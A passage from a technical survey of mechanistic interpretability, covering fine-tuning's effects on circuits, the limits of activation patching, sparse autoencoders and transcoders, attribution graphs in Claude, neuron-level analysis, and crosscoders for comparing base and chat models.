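| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, training all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the entire base model.

They next patched between different prompts to find out what information the heads pass to one another. When they patched certain heads from a prompt that asked about the third box, the model answered with the third object listed in its own prompt. These heads therefore carry a position, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2, and other heads use that position to fetch the object. Each group of heads had the same function in all four models.

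To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected heads in the base model with those of the same heads in the fine-tuned one. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised the base model to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and patching the heads that transmit the position also produced a large gain. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

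The base model could use the transplanted activations, so the two models must still encode this information in compatible ways rather than in unrelated directions. The full recovery is weaker evidence about where the improvement lies, because the fetching heads act last and their outputs already include the benefit of any earlier improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem for late patches in general. The position result narrows down where the improvement could be, but the outputs of those heads also include the benefit of any improvement before them.

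The enhanced circuits were also much larger. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads had the same functions as the old ones. An auditor who tested only the base model's circuit would have explained nearly 90 per cent of the accuracy but missed about a hundred heads. Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and they say more tasks and models are needed to learn whether the result is typical.

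### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Fine-tuning can also seem to remove an ability while leaving it in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch so that they knew what the models had learned. In one experiment, they trained a model to count one letter in a string, almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* in strings where *b* occurred once more than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

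It appears to have done so. The fine-tuned model failed on strings without that pattern, and a probe could still read the number of *a*s from its activations. After Jain and colleagues deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count *a*s again but became worse at the new task. They call such a small, localised addition a wrapper.

Jain and colleagues found similar persistence in models that write children's stories. They trained these models on stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Two of the fine-tuned versions used twists in only 12 per cent of their stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen any. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists. After 30 steps, the two fine-tuned versions used them in 44 and 56 per cent of their stories and the control in 31 per cent, so the ability had survived the fine-tuning.

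The models were small, and the wrappers were clearest when Jain and colleagues fine-tuned with small weight updates. Larger updates sometimes changed the underlying computation. But their results and those of Prakash and colleagues support the hope behind model diffing, that fine-tuning mostly leaves old mechanisms in place.

The two groups draw different lessons for safety. Prakash and colleagues suggest that if developers start from a safe base model, fine-tuning is much less likely to introduce dangerous behaviour. This claim goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from one harmless task. Jain and colleagues warn that safety training may be a wrapper, which a user could remove by accident while fine-tuning for something else. A refusal therefore gives an auditor poor evidence that the model has lost the dangerous ability.

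### Results depend on the test

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If Mary is the giver in the corrupted prompt, both prompts repeat a name, so patching would miss a head that only detects that some name occurs twice. Replacing the giver with a third person, Alice, would reveal that head. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise trying several corrupted prompts.

The choice of metric matters too. Adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, but it can also rise when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's score.

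Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed how much these choices affect the GPT-2 result. They varied whether they ablated heads or the connections between them, the replacement values, and whether they distinguished word positions. The circuit's faithfulness, originally 87 per cent, ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal gave a median well over 100 per cent. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

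This variation arises partly because the ablation methods test different things. Zero ablation also destroys information that is the same in every sentence, so a circuit found with it must include whatever determines that a name comes next. Mean ablation keeps that information and tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct circuit until the researcher specifies both the prompts and the ablation method.

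### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues needed a long series of hand-designed experiments to explain how a small model performs one narrow task. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested more complicated behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, a program that systematically patches the connections in a model and keeps those that matter for the task. Later methods are faster because they estimate the effects of all the patches at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation.

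*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, gave researchers a common test for such methods. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which components to keep did best at locating circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped in a competition on the same benchmark. *IBCircuit* (2026) adds controlled noise to a model to find a whole circuit at once. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent on twelve behaviours, and the agent can then find circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search.

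Automated methods have had particular difficulty with backup heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used ordinary patching to score the importance of groups of heads in the GPT-2 circuit. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. The researchers corrected this ranking by holding some later components at their original values, so that the backups could not compensate. The name movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Their discovery method, which also patches heads in groups, works on models as large as Llama-3.1-8B. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one place at a time cannot detect some interactions, even in idealised cases.

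Once a circuit is found, someone must also explain what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this step still largely requires people, and introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it. Famous circuits make poor test cases because an agent that appears to rediscover one may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the main parts of the indirect-object circuit when simply asked, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues.

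Different automated methods also find different circuits for the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two such methods to six tasks in five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

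Prakash and colleagues checked their Llama circuit against random heads but not against circuits for other tasks, so some of what the four models share may be general-purpose components. This concern is limited, because most of the overlap Li and Subramani found came from MLP layers, which the Llama circuit leaves out.

Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they changed from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. Heads and layers seem too coarse to isolate a task, and neurons too fine to describe it in general. Other researchers build circuits from the features in trained dictionaries, but in Li and Subramani's preliminary tests these circuits were not both consistent and specific either.

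## Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing in Claude

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so a researcher can patch every one. A commercial model has many more, and a single head may take part in many unrelated tasks. The GPT-2 circuit also left the MLPs unexplained. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore worked with smaller units, which are directions that a second network learns from the model's activations. They have tried to trace how these directions affect one another. Anthropic has done much of this work on its Claude models.

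### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers who know what they are looking for can use simpler tools. A linear probe reads one property from an activation *x* by computing

score = w · x + b

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is high for examples (such as harmful requests) labelled as having the property and low for the others.

Steering changes the activation instead:

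x_new = x + αv

The direction *v* often comes from subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set, and α sets the strength. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe cannot establish. But the direction may still not stand for a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked well for one task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated task.

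| Tool | What it needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples labelled for one property | A score for that property on new text |
| Steering vector | Contrasting examples, or a direction from another tool, and a suitable strength | A change in the model's behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder | A very large sample of activations without labels, much computation, and someone to interpret the result | A list of directions that nobody had to name beforehand |

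The main attraction of a feature dictionary is that it can be built without labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault does not have. When labels are available, simple probes often do better.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy activations under an unusual restriction. It has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, but only a few of them should be active at once. An encoder works out how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

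f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b

Here *f* lists the latents' activations, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the attempted copy of *x*. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent and is scaled by λ. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making them longer and the activations smaller.

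For a small example, take the activation (1.8, 3.6, 1.6), a dictionary of four latents, and constants of zero:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Reading | After ReLU | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, −0.6) | 3 | 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0) |
| B | (−0.8, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.72 | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
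| D | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.88 | 0 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to the original activation, so the autoencoder has rewritten three numbers as 3 units of A and 2 units of B. To find out what A means, a researcher reads the passages that activate it, or has a language model read them and suggest a label.

The penalty also introduces a small error. If λ is 0.1, the perfect copy has a loss of 0.5, all from the penalty. Lowering A from 3 to 2.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training favours the slightly wrong copy. Some later dictionaries reduce this bias with a penalty that levels off for strongly active latents.

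Anthropic first trained such dictionaries on a one-layer transformer in October 2023. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the number of latents as a "knob" for the resolution of the analysis. A smaller dictionary gives a less detailed picture that is easier to understand.

Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*) applied it to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Many latents had recognisable meanings, and some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its activation far above the normal range, the model described itself as the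 bridge. This showed that the latent affected the output, but a dictionary for one layer doesn't explain how the model produced that layer's activations or what later layers do with them.

### From a dictionary to a graph

To follow a computation through the layers, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders. A sparse autoencoder copies an activation, whereas a transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its latents can stand in for the MLP's neurons. In their cross-layer version, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

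ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) · a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the latents that read from layer *k*.

A cross-layer transcoder gives a shorter explanation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains that transcoders confined to one layer tend to learn a new version of the same latent at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in the first layer. But if the original model strengthens a signal one layer at a time, the shorter path misrepresents how it works.

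Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. The largest had 10 million latents for the first and 30 million for the second. With the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the research model kept the same top prediction in half of the cases, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. This is too inaccurate to explain individual answers, so the researchers build a corrected replacement for every prompt they study:

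1. Run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and how much each normalisation step rescales the stream, and hold these values fixed.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder got wrong. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
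3. For each active latent *s* and each later latent *t*, compute the link a_s × w_st. Here a_s is the activation of *s*, and w_st adds up all the direct routes by which what *s* writes reaches what *t* reads.
4. Remove the latents and links with little influence on the answer, then group latents with related meanings by hand.

The result is an attribution graph. The connections between latents are linear, so the links into a latent add up exactly to its input. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Each graph applies only to the prompt that produced it, because attention patterns and error terms differ between prompts.

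### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In simplified form:

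```
"capital" ---> say a capital ---+
                                |
"Dallas" ----> Texas -----------+---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
    |                           |
    +-------- shortcut ---------+
```

Each label stands for a group of latents. Latents in the "say Austin" group raise the score of the word "Austin", while those in the "Texas" group respond to things connected with the state.

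Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. They inhibited one group of latents at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is stronger than setting them to zero. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" itself made the model continue with something other than a capital.

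They then took the latents for California from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas group. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention.

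Some of the checks are less informative than they look, because the method holds the layers within an intervention's range at chosen values, which makes the direct effects there match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also labelled and grouped the latents before measuring any effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

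Another of their prompts asked for a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a latent for "green" changed the likely last word, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The model had apparently chosen a rhyme in advance. The researchers found planning latents in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the dictionary lacks latents for some words.

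For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths in the same model for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. When they inhibited the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. Inhibiting the latents for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. They describe the model's method as a network of overlapping rules of thumb, unlike the single procedure that explained most of the small modular-addition network. They could also check their labels for arithmetic latents on every possible input, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had taken a latent for "6 plus 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, are probably less reliable.

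### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. This limits the method's use in auditing, because an auditor can't choose only the prompts on which it works.

One reason for the failures is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent, with an average of 235 latents active per token. Error terms make up the difference exactly, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered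 the refusal. Transcoders copy a model badly on text unlike their training data, which auditors often need to study.

A transcoder that copies the MLPs well may also do so by a different mechanism. To test this, the researchers changed activations in the replacement and original models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for nearby steps than for distant ones.

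Fixing the attention patterns hides another part of the computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head helps the model predict "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which researchers had explained in small transformers years before. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem, because the graph starts from the fact that option B is correct. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for adding explanations of attention, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its list of interpretability papers.

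The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues discovered this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have left these latents out.

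Other weaknesses come from the dictionary itself. As it grows, a broad latent tends to split into several narrow ones. A smaller dictionary merges them but captures less of the model. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Individual latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. In a related problem called absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover. For example, a latent for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. Grouping latents by hand compensates for some of these problems, but it takes time and depends on judgement.

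Two training runs can also produce different dictionaries from the same activations, because training starts from random weights and many sets of directions can give a similar loss. If a researcher trains a separate dictionary on each of two models, a latent may therefore appear in only one dictionary because the training runs differed, even if the models represent the same things.

### Are neurons readable after all?

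Researchers accepted these drawbacks mainly because they believed that individual neurons were unreadable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they measured dictionaries against the output of an MLP, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's activation before the mixing. On Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

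Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They ranked the neurons with a better method of estimating each one's effect on the answer. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller. They also repeated the state-capital experiment on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer. Neither experiment required a dictionary or left error terms.

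Even a small circuit can be made of neurons that are hard to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts. Much of the earlier pessimism about interpreting neurons came from studying only what makes a neuron fire, not what it contributes.

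Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and on the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

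*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire, provides more systematic evidence. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each token in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy, however, because the comparison passages were random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

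In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models against the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

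The number rose with model size in all four families of standard models that inneratom-ai tested, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 latents per token. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the transcoder loses much more information, but it helps explain why dictionaries remain attractive. Readable neurons alone would not make a large model's whole computation readable. The case for them is much stronger for a narrow question, where a few hundred neurons may be enough.

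Neurons are also reasonably useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Because a base model and its fine-tuned version have the same neurons, an auditor can also compare the two models neuron by neuron.

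### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains one answer, but an auditor would prefer a description of the model that holds for every prompt. A transcoder's virtual weights are the same on all inputs, so they seem to offer such a description. Each virtual weight measures the direct effect of one latent on another, and is calculated by multiplying the first latent's output weights by the second's input weights. But when Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a latent that predicts the names of games, many of them connected it to latents with no clear relation to games.

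The likely cause is that all these units communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units. The units' directions therefore overlap, and almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. In the triangle of three features packed into two dimensions, for example, the presence of A lowered the reading for B by ½. Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was their main reason for studying single prompts.

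In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson identified specific interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output scores, and assessed the weights by their effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss on average, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

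The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but the effect is usually very small because other paths through the model outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", which lead to the sensible continuations "T" and "E". A faulty dictionary cannot explain the odd weight, because this path runs directly from an input token to an output token without passing through the transcoder.

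Large weights are sometimes helpful. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. But a weight's size isn't a reliable guide to whether it matters, so someone who compared two checkpoints by their largest virtual weights could mistake a change in interference for a change in behaviour.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing 85 per cent raised it by just under 0.1, but still left about 50 million of the 331 million weights, for a model with a single layer. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so better filtering alone is unlikely to reduce them to a short list. Keeping 90 per cent of the total measured benefit would take an estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly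 three times the number of parameters in the original model.

Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the remaining complexity comes from their choice of units. Describing a model token by token may take millions of weights, while describing it by language or part of speech might take far fewer. Using neurons as the units would not avoid the problem, since neurons also interact through the residual stream.

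## A base model and its chat version compared through one dictionary

Separately trained dictionaries are a poor way to compare a base model with its chat version, because they can differ even where the models do not. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several sets of activations at once. They used it to track features across the layers of one model and to compare two models.

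### One activation and two directions

To train a crosscoder on two models, researchers run both on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, x_base and x_chat. The encoder reads both and gives each latent *j* a single activation:

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · x_base + e_j^chat · x_chat + b_j)

The decoder has two directions for each latent, one per model, and uses the shared activation to rebuild both sets of activations:

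x̂_base = Σ_j f_j · d_j^base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ_j f_j · d_j^chat + b_chat

One latent can therefore represent a feature that is active on the same text in both models, even if fine-tuning has rotated the feature's direction.

Training minimises

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ · Σ_j f_j · (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction. The last term is the sparsity penalty, and it adds up the norms of each latent's two directions. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction raises the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The two norms therefore indicate which model uses the latent. Researchers compare them with the relative norm difference:

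Δ = ½ · [(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1]

A latent with a value of 0 writes only to the base model, one with a value of 1 writes only to the chat model, and one with a value of ½ writes equally to both. Researchers commonly classify latents below 0.1 as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as chat-only.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Anthropic trains Claude to avoid. But most of the exclusive latents had no clear meaning.

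The two directions were closely aligned for nearly all the shared latents, but their correlation was very low or negative for a few thousand. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further. They presented all of this as preliminary work.

### How a shared feature can look chat-only

If only the chat model uses a latent, its base norm should go to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a latent with zero base norm is often not exclusive to the chat model. They identified two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature of both models look chat-only.

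They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Take a one-dimensional example in which a latent's activation is 1 and λ is 0.8. The feature truly contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. For the base model, training can choose among these norms:

| Base norm | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
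| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

For the base model, a norm of zero gives the lowest sum of error and penalty, although it leaves out the whole contribution. For the chat model, the best norm is 0.6, with an error of 0.16 and a penalty of 0.48. In this example, the penalty reduces each contribution by 0.4 and sets any negative result to zero, so 1.0 becomes 0.6 and 0.3 becomes 0. The relative norm difference is then 1, so the latent looks perfectly chat-only. The correct norms would give 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range.

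This error comes from penalising the sum of the two decoder norms, which is also what lets a crosscoder separate the models. Lindsey and colleagues had considered penalising the joint norm, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), instead. In the example, that would give norms of about 0.62 and 0.19, which are still too small but in the correct proportion. However, a joint penalty does not push the smaller norm to zero, so it does not produce a distinct group of exclusive latents.

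The second error is *latent decoupling*. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way and on the same texts. The dictionary can reconstruct the concept in both models with one shared latent, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together. With an activation of 2 and norms of 1, the shared latent incurs a penalty of 0.8 × 2 × (1 + 1) = 3.2. Each latent in the pair incurs 1.6, for the same total. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

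Decoupling can also occur when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. The clearest description would need three latents: one for texts on which both models use the concept, and one for each model's additional texts. A crosscoder can reach the same loss with two latents, each covering all of one model's uses. The apparently chat-only latent then also activates on texts where both models use the concept.

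### Checking a latent against the base model

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits some target *y* over many inputs:

β = the value that minimises Σ_i ‖β · f_j(x_i) · d_j^chat − y_i‖²

Dividing β for the base model by β for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the latent explains only the chat model and near 1 if it explains both equally well.

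For the *error ratio*, the target is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the other latents' contributions. In the shrinkage example, 0.3 remains in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The latent's chat contribution is 0.6, so β is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 for the base model and 1.0 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 for the chat model, which gives a ratio of 0.3. Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely chat-specific only if this ratio is below 0.2, so the falsely chat-specific latent in the example fails the test. The shrinking of the chat norm from 1.0 to 0.6 scales both values of β equally, so it cancels out of the ratio.

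The error ratio cannot detect decoupling, because the base-only twin has already reconstructed the concept and left none of it in the error. Minder and colleagues therefore also calculate a *reconstruction ratio*, which uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation as the target, and require it to be below 0.5. This limit is looser because even genuine chat-specific latents overlap somewhat with other latents in the base reconstruction.

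| Kind of latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Genuinely chat-specific | Near 0 | Low |
| Complete shrinkage (the example above) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (simplest case) | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | Near 1 | Near 1 |

### Gemma 2 2B and its chat version

Minder and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder on layer 13, the middle layer, of the base and chat versions, using a mixture of web text and conversations. About 100 latents were active at a time. The norm comparison identified 3,176 latents as chat-only.

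Most of these failed the tests. On 50 million tokens, many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and some had error ratios up to about 0.5. The researchers also found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, the two latents were often active together, as decoupling predicts. In about 60 per cent of pairs, they were mainly active on different texts, which suggests that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

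The remedy was to enforce the crosscoder's sparsity with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on norms. Bussmann and colleagues had developed this method for sparse autoencoders. In a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the *n* × *k* strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Inputs therefore have *k* active latents on average, though a complicated one can have more. The crosscoder version ranks activations after multiplying each by the sum of its latent's two norms.

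Without the penalty, the best norms in the shrinkage example are the correct ones, 1.0 and 0.3. Decoupling also becomes a disadvantage, because a pair of latents uses two of the limited places where a shared latent would use one.

With *k* set to 100, the BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer apparently chat-only latents, but most of them passed both tests. For a fairer comparison, Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference. At every cutoff they tried, more of these were chat-specific than of the original set. The relative norm difference now agreed well with latent scaling (correlations of 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio). The same problems with the penalty appeared in two Llama models and in a Gemma crosscoder trained by other researchers.

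### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own, and compared this with the divergence for unaltered base activations.

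On 512 conversations, using all the latents closed 59 per cent of the gap over full responses and 78 per cent over the second to tenth tokens, where the two models differ most. The two crosscoders did almost equally well on this test, but the norms were a good guide to which latents mattered only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In that crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference closed 50 per cent of the gap over those early tokens, and the other half closed only 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half. Ranking the original crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

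Minder and colleagues also tested what the crosscoder fails to capture by combining the base reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than the latents did. An auditor who reads only the latents would miss much of what fine-tuning changed, especially after the first few words of an answer.

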